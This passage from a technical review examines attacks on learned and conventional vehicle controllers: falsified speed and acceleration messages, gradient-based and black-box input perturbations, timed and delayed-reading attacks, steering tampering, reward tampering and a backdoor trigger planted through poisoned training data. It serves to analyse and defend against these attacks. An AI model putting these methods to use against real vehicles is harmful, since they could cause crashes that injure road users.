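Policy studies may therefore overstate what a roadside attacker can do, but they may also understate it, because the small limits they usually set on changes to the input rule out phantom vehicles. Their assumptions fit much better with an attacker already inside the car's network.

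The closest link between the two literatures is an experiment by Buddareddygari and colleagues, who attacked a learned policy through an object in the scene. They trained an actor-critic policy to drive a simulated racing car, then optimised a grey pattern on a rectangle fixed to the ground. The pattern affected the policy only by appearing in its ordinary view of the track. In three scenarios, the pattern steered the car to the attacker's chosen location within 25 time steps, while random patterns had little effect. But the attacker had complete knowledge of the policy and could use almost the full range of brightness. The policy's view was also a simplified image from above, which no car's camera provides. The attack weakened when part of the object was out of view.

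*Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) tested a more realistic attack, in which black lines were painted on the road in CARLA, and measured its effect by the driving infractions it caused.

Both experiments involved models that drive from images. For a DQN that receives a list of positions and speeds, the two steps of an attack have so far been shown only separately. Physical attacks can produce false gaps and phantom vehicles, and false numbers can change a policy's decisions. A convincing test would record the errors that real attacks cause in a tracker's output, including how long they last and which numbers change together, and then feed those errors to the policy.

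## Car-following with falsified speed reports

Following another car is one of the simplest driving decisions. The follower stays in its lane and controls only its speed, so the damage from a false report is easy to calculate by hand. In a model by Ferdowsi and colleagues, a false radio message closed a 20-metre gap in 40 seconds. They also asked whether a follower could learn which reports to trust while an attacker learned how to deceive it.

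### From a false speed to a lost gap

The follower changes its speed $v_f$ in proportion to the difference between the leader's estimated speed and its own:

$$\dot v_f = \lambda\,(\hat v_l - v_f)$$

In the simulations, the reaction parameter $\lambda$ was 1 per second, so the follower removes about 63% of any speed difference within a second. Each of the four sources (camera, radar, V2X message and roadside sensor) reports the leader's true speed $v_l$ plus some noise $e_k$ and the attacker's error $a_k$. The weights $w_k$ sum to 1, which gives

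$$\hat v_l = v_l + \sum_k w_k e_k + \sum_k w_k a_k$$

The last sum is the speed bias, $b$. If the leader's speed is constant, the follower settles at $v_l + b$, and after $t$ seconds the gap has shrunk by

$$b\left(t - \frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\right)$$

Suppose the speed in the leader's message is 1 m/s too high and the message has a weight of 0.25. The bias is then 0.25 m/s, and the gap shrinks by 9.75 metres in 40 seconds. When the attack stops, the gap shrinks by another 0.25 metres while the follower slows to the leader's speed. The follower never recovers these 10 metres because the rule does not use distance.

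The follower can avoid this attack by giving the message no weight. Ignoring one source is not enough when the attacker can falsify all four, by up to 0.5 m/s for the camera, 1 m/s each for the radar and the message, and 1.5 m/s for the roadside sensor. If every error is positive and at its limit, a follower restricted to non-negative weights minimizes its bias by relying entirely on the camera, which leaves a bias of 0.5 m/s.

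The attacker doesn't need to know the weights. If it adds 0.5 m/s to every source, all four reports give the same wrong speed, and any weights that sum to 1 produce a bias of 0.5 m/s. After 100 seconds, the gap has shrunk by 49.5 metres.

### Two learners in a zero-sum game

Ferdowsi and colleagues model the contest as a zero-sum game. At every time step, the follower chooses four weights and the attacker chooses four errors. The attacker tries to increase the *regret*, which is the squared difference between the actual gap and the safe gap, and the follower tries to reduce it. Because the difference is squared, the attacker also gains by making the gap too wide, which wastes road space.

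A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The strategies may be mixed, meaning a player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. For example, the follower might rely mainly on the radar in some steps and on the camera in others, so the attacker can't predict which it will rely on more.

The equilibrium strategies were too hard to derive analytically, so both players learn by Q-learning. Neither player observes the other's choices. Each receives its own recent choices and the recent errors in the gap. These inputs pass through an LSTM, a neural network with a memory for sequences, and the network estimates the value of each possible choice. Training uses random exploration and a replay memory, much like the lorry's DQN.

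The length of this history follows from the speed rule. At each step of $T$ seconds, the follower's speed moves a fraction $\lambda T$ of the way towards the estimated speed, so the influence of an old report is multiplied by $1-\lambda T$. Ferdowsi and colleagues neglect reports whose influence has fallen below 0.001, which they say takes 66 steps, or 6.6 seconds.

The printed sampling period of 1 can't be right, because with $\lambda = 1$ the follower would adopt each new estimate in full and ignore older ones. A period of 0.1 seconds gives $\log 0.001/\log 0.9 = 65.6$, which rounds up to 66 steps and matches the 6.6 seconds. Each player's history then contains 330 numbers, with four choices and one gap error for each step.

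A more serious problem is the claim that the learning converges to a mixed equilibrium. Ferdowsi and colleagues argue that an equilibrium exists, but not that Q-learning reaches it. The standard guarantee for Q-learning assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed, whereas here each learner's environment includes another learner that keeps changing. If the follower learns to trust the radar, the attacker learns to falsify it. The follower then switches to the camera, and both may keep switching indefinitely. Q-learning also has no direct way to represent a deliberately random strategy, because it picks the action with the highest estimated value.

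(The existence argument needs a small repair too. The weights only have to sum to 1, so 100 and −99 would be allowed, and the usual theorems require bounded choices. Restricting the weights to non-negative values would fix this.)

### What the learned weights achieved

In the first simulation, the attacker could falsify only the V2X message, by up to 1 m/s. The follower learned to shift weight from the message to the other, noisier sources, and the regret fell to zero within 100 seconds. This is a success because the follower did not know in advance which source was false or how noisy each one was.

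The problem is also fairly easy. A follower could discard the highest and lowest of the four reports and average the other two. If three sources report about 20 m/s and the fourth reports 21, the result is about 20 from the first step, without any learning. This rule would have been a stronger baseline than the paper's Kalman filter.

The return to zero regret is also slightly puzzling. Removing the bias stops the gap from shrinking but doesn't restore the metres already lost. To regain them, the follower has to drive more slowly than the leader, so it has to underestimate the leader's speed. This could happen if the attacker switched to negative errors, if the follower gave the false message a negative weight, or if noise lowered the estimate.

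In the second simulation, the attacker could falsify all four sources and injected errors close to their limits. The follower put most of its weight on one source for short periods, which Ferdowsi and colleagues interpret as an attempt to deceive the attacker. Regret rose abruptly in the first 10 seconds and then stayed almost constant, with the gap nearly 10 metres from its safe value.

The 10-metre loss is much less than the 49.5 metres that a constant error of 0.5 m/s on every source would have caused. The learned attacker therefore did not find a simple and more damaging strategy, and 10 metres can't be taken as a worst case. If the plotted seconds were really steps of 0.1 seconds, a 10-metre loss would be plausible, but the levelling-off would still be odd, since a constant bias keeps closing the gap.

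The Kalman baseline did worse because its weights were fixed and depended only on noise. For example, if the typical noise is 0.1 m/s for the message and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 m/s for the other sources, weighting each source by the inverse of its squared noise gives the message 70% of the total weight. Adding a false 1 m/s to the message then biases the speed estimate by 0.7 m/s. An attacker that learns to exploit these weights can keep doing so because they never change.

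### Using the gap as well as the speed

The remedy that Ferdowsi and colleagues suggest, feeding the spacing error back into the speed rule, probably matters more than the choice of weights. In its simplest form, the rule becomes

$$\dot v_f = \lambda\,(\hat v_l - v_f) + k\,(d - d^*)$$

where $d$ is the gap, $d^*$ is the desired gap and $k$ sets the strength of the correction. With a constant speed bias $b$, the car no longer closes in indefinitely. It settles at the leader's true speed with a gap that is $\lambda b/k$ too short. For a bias of 0.5 m/s, $\lambda = 1$ and $k = 0.2$, that is 2.5 metres, however long the attack lasts. The attacker can still falsify the gap itself, but 5 metres of false gap then costs 5 metres of real gap and no more.

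A later paper, *Cyber-Physical Security and Safety of Autonomous Connected Vehicles* (Ferdowsi, Ali and colleagues, 2018), builds the gap into the controller from the start. It defines the safe gap as the distance the follower needs to stop when braking at 2.5 m/s², which is 80 metres at 20 m/s. Every 0.1 seconds, the controller chooses the acceleration that should bring the next gap as close as possible to this distance.

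The table shows how a constant false input changes the gap under each rule at 20 m/s, according to the published equations, ignoring noise and acceleration limits. The middle column uses $\lambda = 1$ and $k = 0.2$.

| False input | Speed-only rule | Speed rule with gap feedback | Later controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's speed 1 m/s too high | Shrinks by 1 m every second | 5 m too short | 0.1 m too short |
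| Own speed 1 m/s too low | Shrinks by 1 m every second | 5 m too short | 7.9 m too short |
| Gap 5 m too large | No effect | 5 m too short | 5 m too short |

A false leader speed barely affects the later controller, at least when its gap estimate is accurate. However, the Kalman filter that predicts the gap also uses the leader's speed. If the filter corrects a tenth of its prediction error at each step, falsifying the speed by 1 m/s shifts the estimated gap by another 0.9 metres.

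This version treats the choice of trustworthy speed sensors as a *multi-armed bandit* problem instead of training an opponent. In such a problem, a program repeatedly picks one of several options without knowing in advance how well each performs, and balances trying new ones against using the best so far. Here, the options are subsets of the four sensors that report the leader's speed. The program checks each report against the measured motion. If the follower drives at 20 m/s and the gap shrinks by 5 centimetres in 0.1 seconds, the leader must be driving at 19.5 m/s, so a report of 20.5 m/s looks suspicious.

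In the simulations, the program identified the attack in under four seconds, however many sensors the attacker falsified. Ferdowsi and colleagues consider this fast enough because the car travels 80 metres in that time, which equals the safe gap. But the car still needs those 80 metres to brake. If an attack hid the leader's braking for the full four seconds and the leader braked at 8 m/s², the follower would hit it at about 60 km/h. The argument barely holds even if the leader brakes as gently as the follower, and it fails if the leader brakes harder.

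The printed limit on the controller's braking, 0.25 m/s², also looks like a misprint for 2.5 m/s². In one test, the leader's speed suddenly drops from 75 to 5 km/h and the gap stays safe. At 0.25 m/s², the follower would close in by about 750 metres before matching the leader's speed.

The later method also beat a plain Kalman filter. When the attacker raised the readings of the least noisy sensor of each type by 50%, the regret grew steadily with the filter alone but stayed near zero with the new checks. However, a 50% error is easy to notice. In a separate comparison of error sizes, the program learned to avoid large errors sooner than small ones.

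### A steady error passes through a filter

A Kalman filter limits how far one false reading can move an estimate, but a sustained error gets through anyway. Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu (2026), in *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems*, work this out for a car's reading of its own speed. If the current estimate is $\hat v$ and the filter moves a fraction $K$ of the way towards each new reading, a single reading pushes the estimate above a threshold $v_{\text{thr}}$ only if it exceeds

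$$\frac{v_{\text{thr}} - (1-K)\,\hat v}{K}$$

With an estimate of 20 m/s, a threshold of 21 m/s and $K = 0.2$, a single false reading has to exceed 25 m/s to push the estimate above the threshold. But four consecutive readings of 22 m/s, none of which looks absurd, have the same effect.

In their simulation, a sustained positive error in the car's own speed first widened the gap and then made it collapse towards zero. The widening is expected because the controller targets a longer gap at higher speed. With a two-second headway and braking at 3.4 m/s², the target is about 99 metres at 20 m/s and 115 metres at 22 m/s. This formula does not explain the collapse, since it implies that the dangerous error would be one that makes the car seem slower than it is. Yet Ben Othmane and colleagues also cite an earlier CARLA test in which a reported speed fixed at 90 km/h always led to a crash, while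 60 km/h did not. Something else in these controllers is probably responsible.

Their remedy is a learned detector that triggers emergency braking and keeps the brakes on. They prove that this prevents a collision if, among other conditions, the detector is perfectly accurate and responds within the headway time. In simulation, the time until a crash rose sharply once the detector's accuracy exceeded roughly 0.95. That accuracy could still be far too low for everyday use. If the remaining 5% meant one false alarm in every 20 checks, the car would make an emergency stop on a clear road after 20 checks on average.

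### Platoons with false acceleration messages

In a platoon, a convoy of automated vehicles with short gaps, each car often receives the acceleration of the car ahead by radio, so it can react before the gap changes. Vyas and Dey (2025), in *Secure Control of Connected and Autonomous Electrified Vehicles Under Adversarial Cyber-Attacks*, use a standard controller of this kind:

$$u = k_p\,e + k_d\,\dot e + a_c$$

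Here $u$ is the requested acceleration, $e$ is the actual gap minus the desired gap, $a_c$ is the reported acceleration, and $k_p$ is 0.7. A constant false acceleration $\Delta$ shifts the gap by $-\Delta/k_p$. With the 10 m/s² used in their main test, the gap shrinks by 14.3 metres, ignoring the car's battery electronics, which they also attack. The desired gap is 17 metres at 20 m/s but 11 metres at 10 m/s, so the cars would collide at the lower speed.

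Vyas and Dey trained a PPO policy to add a correction of up to 10 m/s² in either direction. The policy receives the gap error and a *residual*, the difference between the car's measured motion and the motion a model predicts. The reward is 10 when the gap is within a metre of its target and −1000 otherwise. In simulation, the undefended car came closer than the 5-metre safety limit, while the defended car kept a safe gap. The defence worked for false accelerations of up to 15 m/s² but failed at 16, when the correction was already at its limit and the ordinary gap feedback had to compensate for the rest.

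Few road cars can brake or accelerate at the limit of 15 m/s², so a simple plausibility check would reject a message that implied it. The defence also assumes, generously, that the follower has a model of the preceding car that supplies its true speed and acceleration without any radio link. The follower uses this model to compute the residual, but if it had this information it would hardly need the message.

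A simpler approach is to limit each message's influence. In the controller above, capping the contribution of the reported acceleration at 1 m/s² would reduce the maximum gap error from 14.3 metres to 1.4, but the car would respond more slowly when the leader really does brake hard. *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (Lyons, Boldrer and Ferranti, 2025) develops a more refined version without learning. An ordinary sensor-based controller keeps the car safe, and the limits on the radio-based term depend on the current state. This design guarantees no rear-end collisions even if the false messages go undetected. The guarantee covers attacks on communication, so the car's own sensors still have to be right.

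Another option is to estimate the false data and subtract them. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks*, give each radio link its own estimator and prove that the platoon's errors eventually stay within a fixed range. This holds even if the false value grows without limit, as long as it doesn't change too quickly. The method is therefore well suited to attacks that grow slowly, which can be hard for an alarm to catch.

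Javidi-Niroumand and Sargolzaei (2025), in *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Parameter Tuning Approach for a Secure Cooperative Adaptive Cruise*, used reinforcement learning only to tune the parameters of a model-based controller. Tuning made the estimates of the injected data about 50% more accurate and improved the safe following distance by 76%. These gains are relative to the same controller before tuning, so they depend on how good the original parameters were.

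### Replacing a corrupted cruise control

In *TRACER* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a learned policy takes over control of the car's speed during an attack. It does so when the readings imply an unusual relationship between the car's acceleration and its speed, gap or closing speed. The policy learns by imitating attack-free driving, with noise added to some of its training data.

The test used a simulated 300-metre ring road with six vehicles, one of which used cruise control. Each attack lasted 30 seconds. The table's middle column gives the variation in the attacked car's speed relative to its leader's. This value was 0.50 without an attack. The last column gives the average gap error after the learned policy had taken over.

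| Attack | Speed variation during attack | Gap error after takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors in the acceleration command | 19.9 | 0.29 m |
| Car follows a more distant vehicle | 13.7 | 0.21 m |
| Random errors in gap and relative speed | 3.0 | 0.41 m |
| Data about another vehicle's leader | 1.0 | 0.28 m |
| The same, with a delay | 0.8 | 0.25 m |
| Own speed frozen at its initial value | 0.01 | 0.32 m |

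The takeover worked in all 60 test episodes, usually within 0.1 seconds. It took 8.7 seconds on average when the attacker froze the speed reading, because in steady traffic a frozen reading remains nearly correct for some time. Against every attack, the new policy had the smallest gap error of the seven methods tested, but in five of the six cases its lead over the second-best method was smaller than that method's variation between runs.

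A small speed error does not guarantee a small gap error. Against the frozen reading, a rival method using a Transformer, a common type of sequence model, had the lowest speed error of all, at 0.06 m/s, but its gap error averaged 10 metres. A speed error of 0.06 m/s adds at most 1.8 metres over 30 seconds, so the rest of the gap error was probably there from the start.

The main weakness of the test is its steady traffic. Based on the published errors, the gap without an attack averaged about 33.7 metres and never fell below 33.4, so a policy that ignored every input and held its usual speed might have done nearly as well. The takeover thresholds also came from this steady traffic, so an accurate report of hard braking might trigger a takeover too. The test would be much better if the lead car braked sharply during the attack.

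### False commands instead of false reports

Of these attacks, only the random errors in the acceleration command falsify the controller's output rather than its inputs. In *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and Shi (2025) trained PPO and SAC attackers to add false values to a simulated car's speed and steering commands. The attackers were rewarded for moving the car farther from its intended path and penalized for the effort of the attack and for being detected.

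The detector compared the car's estimated state with the state it had predicted. It flagged only 7–8% of the attacked steps in one scenario and 13–15% in the other. These figures are hard to interpret without the detector's false-alarm rate, because random alarms on 7% of all steps would also catch about 7% of the attacked ones. SAC caused more than twice as much path error as PPO but used more than twice the effort.

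Since the sensors are correct, the controller can still detect that the car is off course and try to correct it. A follower with a falsified speed report cannot do this, because its speed already appears to be right.

Wang and colleagues also criticise an earlier learned defence against false commands because it was designed for one learned attacker and its performance against other attacks is unknown. The same objection applies to the follower that learned its sensor weights, because it faced only an attacker that had not found the simple strategy of adding 0.5 m/s to every source.

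## How small input errors cause wrong decisions

For the car-following rules, the most damaging false input can be found with a few lines of algebra. A deep Q-network has thousands of weights and is too complex to analyze by hand, but an attacker with a copy of it can use a computer to find the most harmful input errors.

Suppose a car is on a highway and a faster vehicle is approaching from behind in the left lane. The car's network assigns a value of 8.3 to "keep lane" and 8.1 to "change left", so the car keeps its lane by a margin of 0.2. The attacker can change each input by at most 0.05 scaled units, which is 5 metres or 1 m/s in the highway example. The table lists invented sensitivities for four inputs. An input's sensitivity is how much the margin changes when that input rises by one scaled unit.

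| Input | Sensitivity | Injected error | Effect on margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the vehicle ahead | 1.5 | −5 m | −0.075 |
| Speed of the vehicle ahead | 1.2 | −1 m/s | −0.060 |
| Gap to the vehicle behind on the left | −1.0 | +5 m | −0.050 |
| Speed of the vehicle behind on the left | 0.8 | −1 m/s | −0.040 |

Each of the four errors removes less than half of the margin, but all of them favour "change left". Together they lower the margin by 0.225, to −0.025, and the car pulls out in front of the faster vehicle. If the errors' signs were random, all four would favour "change left" only one time in 16.

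This advantage grows with the number of inputs. With 24 readings that can each move the margin by 0.02, aligned errors move it by 0.48, while random errors typically move it by about 0.1 ($0.02 \times \sqrt{24}$). The attacker could then reverse the decision with errors of only 2.1 metres and 0.4 m/s.

Reversing a close decision isn't always serious. If the Q-values are right, the wrong choice here lowers the expected return by 0.2, equivalent to raising the probability of a crash by about 2.4 percentage points. An attack does more harm if it reverses close decisions repeatedly, or if it reverses a decision that wasn't close, which is possible wherever the network is oversensitive.

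### Computing the errors

The attacker's problem at a single time step is

$$\max_{\delta}\ F(o+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every input } i$$

For a DQN, $F$ can be the Q-value of the attacker's target action minus the Q-value of the action the car would otherwise take. For a continuous command, $F$ can measure how close the command is to the attacker's target.

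The one-step solution, called the fast gradient sign method, is

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_o F(o)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_o F$ gives how strongly $F$ responds to each input, like the sensitivities in the table. Only its signs matter, because the bound applies to each input separately and the attacker gains by changing each one by the full amount allowed. If the network were linear, this would be the best possible attack.

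Real networks bend. A false gap of 2 metres might favour a lane change while the next 3 metres work against it, and the one-step method would still use all 5. The iterative version takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$u_{k+1} = \Pi\big(u_k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla F(u_k))\big), \qquad u_0 = o$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any input that is more than $\epsilon$ from its true value back within that limit. In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) used 50 steps of size $\epsilon/50$ against policies that controlled a car's acceleration.

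### What epsilon means on the road

Published bounds also need converting into metres and m/s, which requires knowing the scaling. Zhang and colleagues state theirs in the 2023 study of lane changing, with positions from −100 to 100 metres and speeds from 0 to 20 m/s. They tuned their attack to keep the distortion within 0.2, which they describe as a 10% deviation from the original value. But if the software maps each range onto −1 to 1, 0.2 is 10% of the whole range, which for a position is 20 metres, however near the other vehicle is. A car 10 metres ahead could then appear 30 metres ahead or 10 metres behind, whereas a 10% deviation from its original position would be only 1 metre.

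*Sharpening the Spear* uses bounds from 0.05 to 0.1 without stating the scaling. Its policies observe vehicles up to 200 metres away, and the top speed is 15 m/s, so those are natural scales to assume.

| Study and scaling | Bound | Position error | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway example (100 m, 20 m/s) | 0.05 | 5 m | 1 m/s |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.2 | 20 m | 2 m/s |
| *Sharpening the Spear*, assumed (200 m, 15 m/s) | 0.05 | 10 m | 0.75 m/s |
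| *Sharpening the Spear*, assumed (200 m, 15 m/s) | 0.1 | 20 m | 1.5 m/s |

If the inputs were in metres and metres per second instead, 0.05 would be 5 centimetres, and the results would be far more alarming. Without knowing the scaling, nobody can tell whether such an attack exploits a fragile network or hides a nearby car. Even a sensible driver might crash if they believed an oncoming vehicle was 20 metres further away than it was.

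### What the attacker has to know

The gradient methods require the network's weights. An attacker who can only submit observations and read the outputs can estimate the gradient instead. The program adds a small change $\mu u$ in a random direction $u$ and measures the effect:

$$\hat g = \frac{F(o+\mu u) - F(o)}{\mu}\,u$$

If a step of 0.01 raises $F$ from −0.200 to −0.193, the slope in that direction is 0.7. The attack adds up such estimates over several random directions to approximate the gradient, then uses the gradient's signs as before.

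Zhang and colleagues attacked their DQN and DDPG policies this way at every decision, using up to 100 steps per attack. Most successful attacks needed fewer than 50. They pushed the DQN towards "accelerate", so that it would never change lane, and DDPG towards full throttle and a right turn. Over 100 episodes, the average reward fell from 311 to 108 for the DQN and from 233 to 45 for DDPG.

The falls of 65% and 80% are large, but the study does not report collision rates or the effect of random errors of the same size. The errors may have been so big that random ones could have caused part of the damage. The attacker is also stronger than "queries only" suggests, because it could rewrite every sensor reading and test hundreds of false observations per decision.

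An attacker may not need to query the real policy. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, built an attack from 20 recorded safe drives and a simulator of the same task. They trained a substitute driver in the simulator and a second network to score whether a situation resembles the recordings or those the substitute gets into. A third network, trained on the recordings, predicts the next observation after each action. The attack searches for input errors that make the substitute choose actions whose predicted next observations score as unlike the safe recordings as possible. It then applies the same errors to the real policy's input.

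One experiment tested the attack on a small robot car driving around an indoor track. The policy received 130 numbers, 128 of them computed from the camera image, and the attack altered those numbers rather than the image itself. The car left the track in 17 of 19 runs. It stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack and all 5 runs with random errors under the same bound. With access to the policy's gradients, the attack succeeded in 5 of 5 runs, so keeping the weights secret offered little protection. In simulated tasks with other vehicles and drones, recordings of a different policy worked about as well as recordings of the target policy.

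The result in the driving simulator MetaDrive is much weaker evidence of danger. The attack raised the average number of violations per episode from 0.01 to 11.9, but a violation meant only exceeding 10 km/h, and an episode could last 1,001 steps. The reward fell only from 257 to 247, so a developer who monitored only the reward would have missed the attack.

### Choosing the moment

Most of a drive offers an attacker little. In the earlier example of a car crossing a road, leaving at once was safe and leaving one second later led to a collision. A false reading that made the car hesitate for that second would cause the crash, while the same false reading ten seconds earlier would achieve nothing. An attack budget forces the attacker to find such moments:

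$$\tilde o_t = o_t + x_t\,\delta_t, \qquad x_t \in \{0,1\}, \qquad \sum_t x_t \le \Gamma$$

The attacker interferes at step $t$ if $x_t = 1$, and $\Gamma$ is the budget. The gradient at one step doesn't show whether a better opportunity is coming, so several recent studies train an adversary to decide when to attack. In *Sharpening the Spear*, the adversary receives the car's observation, the action the car is about to take and the number of attacks left. It chooses whether to attack and which acceleration to induce, and the iterative gradient method then computes the input errors. The adversary is rewarded only when an attack causes a collision.

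This reward makes training difficult because an adversary that attacks at random seldom causes a crash to learn from. Training is also difficult because the adversary's choice of acceleration has no effect at steps where it doesn't attack. Wei and colleagues used a similar adversary and excluded those steps when training that choice. Fan, Lei and Chang instead gave the adversary a teacher, a network trained to imitate 250,000 recorded decisions from earlier successful attackers, and reduced the teacher's influence as the adversary improved.

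They tested policies on an unprotected left turn and on merging from a ramp, both in SUMO. The bound was 0.05, and the adversary could interfere in at most 4 of up to 30 steps. The table shows collision rates averaged over five training runs.

| Policy and task | No attack | Learned adversary | Adversary with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, left turn | 2% | 54.7% | 63.7% |
| PPO, merging | 0% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
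| SAC, left turn | 1% | 72.3% | 81.2% |
| SAC, merging | 1% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| TD3, left turn | 1% | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| TD3, merging | 0% | 65.5% | 56.0% |

With the teacher, the adversary attacked about three times per episode, so false data at a tenth of the steps was enough to make most drives end in a crash. The teacher clearly helped the adversary only against TD3 on the left turn. It apparently made attacks on TD3 less effective during merging, and its other gains were no larger than the variation between training runs.

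Allowing larger errors did not always cause more collisions. The teacher, acting alone with four attacks, caused collisions in 16% of PPO's merges at an error bound of 0.05 but only 8% at 0.1. Raising the budget to seven attacks at the smaller bound increased the rate to 53%. On the left turn, raising the bound and raising the budget helped the attacker about equally. More attacks can apparently help an attacker with poor timing more than larger errors do.

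These collision rates probably overstate the fragility of a well-trained policy. The driving policies were trained for only 14,000 steps, or roughly 500 episodes, and the adversaries for 512,000. A lorry policy in an earlier example still crashed regularly after 100,000 training iterations. The main comparison also doesn't show how much the timing of the attacks contributed, because every attacker learned its own timing and none attacked at random moments.

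### Real readings at the wrong time

*STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) describes an attack that only delays real readings, whereas the attacks above all invent numbers. The attacker replaces either the camera image or the numerical inputs (the car's speed and planned route) with the real reading from ten steps earlier and leaves the other input current. Software that combines sensors usually matches messages by timestamp and does not check whether their contents belong to the same moment, so an old reading with a false timestamp can pass. Each reading also looks normal on its own.

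The harm depends on how much has changed in the meantime. If $C$ is the policy's greatest sensitivity to its inputs, a delay of $k$ steps can change the action by at most

$$|\pi(\tilde o_t) - \pi(o_t)| \le C\,|o_{t-k} - o_t|$$

On an empty straight road, an image delayed by ten steps is almost identical to the current one, so the delay has no effect. But if the vehicle ahead has just braked, the delayed image still shows a comfortable gap.

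As in the budget-limited attacks, a learned adversary chooses when to interfere, but it also chooses which input to delay. It observes the policy's commands but not its weights. The tests used dense traffic in CARLA. Each episode lasted up to 50 steps, and the adversary could attack at most 30 of them. The first two policies drove from a camera image and numerical inputs. The third used a vision-language model, and the attack delayed only its image inputs. Each cell gives the collision rate.

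| Attack | PPO | SAC | Vision-language policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 2.8% | 2% |
| One input delayed at random times | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Both inputs delayed at random times | 12.0% | 5.2% | 2% |
| Gradient-based errors at learned times | 16.8% | 16.8% | 2% |
| Delays at learned times (STA) | 35.6% | 18.2% | 62% |

Delaying one input at random did no measurable harm. PPO's crash rate fell from 6.8% to 4.0%, but with 250 episodes per figure, that is a drop from 17 crashes to 10, which could easily be chance. Delaying both inputs at random may have hurt PPO slightly. Learned timing did far more damage to PPO and the vision-language policy, with fewer attacks (24 per episode against PPO, compared with about 29 for the random delays). Against SAC, STA was no more effective than the gradient-based attack, and against a policy trained with an adversary it was clearly less effective.

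The vision-language result is the most striking, because random delays affected even more steps and caused almost no collisions. This may be because random delays alternate between old and current images, which lets the policy correct itself, while the learned attacker holds the old image for several steps in a row. Xiong and Chang do not report which steps the attacker chose. A simple comparison would be to delay the image for 30 consecutive steps without any learning. If that caused as many crashes, the learned timing would matter less than the results suggest.

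The attack budget is also generous, at 30 of 50 steps, whereas *Sharpening the Spear* allowed interference in less than a seventh of the drive. The adversary trained against the fixed driving policy for 800,000 steps, so a real attacker would need a simulator and a copy of the policy, or something very similar, to train against.

The earlier lidar-delay test covered only perception, while STA shows the effect on driving, at least in simulation. Checking each reading's true age would address the weakness directly.

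### A driver that false readings did not affect

Some learned drivers are less sensitive. In their 2024 conference poster, *Robustness of RL-Based Autonomous Driving to Adversarial Inputs*, He and Mori attacked a simple Q-learning driver in the racing simulator TORCS, and almost none of the attacks succeeded. They added errors of 0.1 and 0.3 to the driver's readings of lane position and heading, in the direction that made a crash more likely, but only while the car was turning and already to one side of the lane.

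He and Mori attribute this to the coarse steering. The driver chose among only five steering values (0.5, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.5), so a small error seldom changed its choice. Coarse actions can't be the whole explanation, because the DQN that Zhang and colleagues attacked also had just five actions. The attacks also differed. He and Mori added fixed errors to a few readings, whereas Zhang and colleagues searched for the most harmful combination of errors across all the readings. The poster is good evidence that a simple driver can withstand crude errors, but it doesn't show that the driver would withstand optimised ones.

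He and Mori then left the readings alone and changed the driver's chosen steering to a neighbouring value. This succeeded in about 60% of 50 runs, and in 78% with a trigger that fired more often. The comparison is a little unfair to steering, since moving to a neighbouring value can be a sharp change, such as from 0.1 to 0.5. It still shows that coarse actions offer no protection once an attacker can alter them.

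Wu, Zhou and colleagues studied such attacks on a motorway in CARLA in *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*. A car travelling at 16 m/s had to overtake six slower vehicles while a learned attacker added errors to its steering. The attacker could not read the car's own sensors and relied on an extra camera or motion sensor. The bound here limits the steering change the attacker can add, and a bound of 1 allows a change as large as the driver can request.

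At that bound, the camera-based attack cut the driver's reward by about 84%. Its effect fell sharply as the bound dropped from 0.75 to 0.25, probably because the driver could correct smaller errors. The motion-sensor version was slightly weaker, likely because it had no direct view of the other vehicles.

Wu and colleagues compared an end-to-end driver trained with SAC with a conventional one that planned a path and followed it with a feedback controller. More than half of attacks succeeded once the average effort reached about 0.5 against the learned driver and 0.6 against the conventional one. Successful attacks caused a collision after an average of 0.87 seconds with the learned driver and 1.14 seconds with the conventional one, which leaves a human driver no time to react.

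The feedback controller is a plausible reason for the difference, because it corrects the car's path immediately. The learned driver also had accurate inputs, but its reward balanced precise steering against speed. However, the test does not isolate this cause, because one driver used map information and the other used camera images. The gap between 0.5 and 0.6 is also fairly uncertain, with ten runs at each bound.

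### Falsified training

An attacker can also corrupt the training before the car drives. Demontis and colleagues point out that some attackers can even change the learning algorithm's code.

In *reward tampering*, the attacker changes the rewards the policy receives while it trains. The attacker has to change which behaviour has the highest return over the whole drive, so crude changes may fail. For example, reversing the sign of the crash term in the highway-env reward would add about 1.3 to the reward for crashing, but the policy would still avoid crashes because it would lose about 7 points of future reward by crashing (with a discount factor of 0.9).

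Abdullah Hosseini and Junaid Qadir used PPO to train a policy to follow a lane in the simulator of Duckietown, a teaching and research platform built around small robot cars. According to Duckietown's summary, the policy learned to drive the wrong way along the road when they tampered with its rewards. When they instead altered its camera images slightly during training, it learned to drive in circles. Both failures would be obvious in the first test drive.

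*Backdoors* are much harder to notice. The yellow sticker on the stop sign in the earlier example was a backdoor's *trigger*. *Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) uses ordinary combinations of speeds and gaps as triggers. It attacks an actor-critic policy that controlled one of 21 cars on a simulated 230-metre ring road and smoothed out stop-and-go waves, much like the controllers later tested on Interstate 24.

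The researchers retrained this policy on about 80,000 genuine examples mixed with 800 false ones. The false examples taught it to accelerate gently when it was driving at about 4 m/s, about 2.4 metres behind a car moving at about 2 m/s. The researchers chose trigger values well within the spread of the genuine data, so a search for outliers would not have found the false examples.

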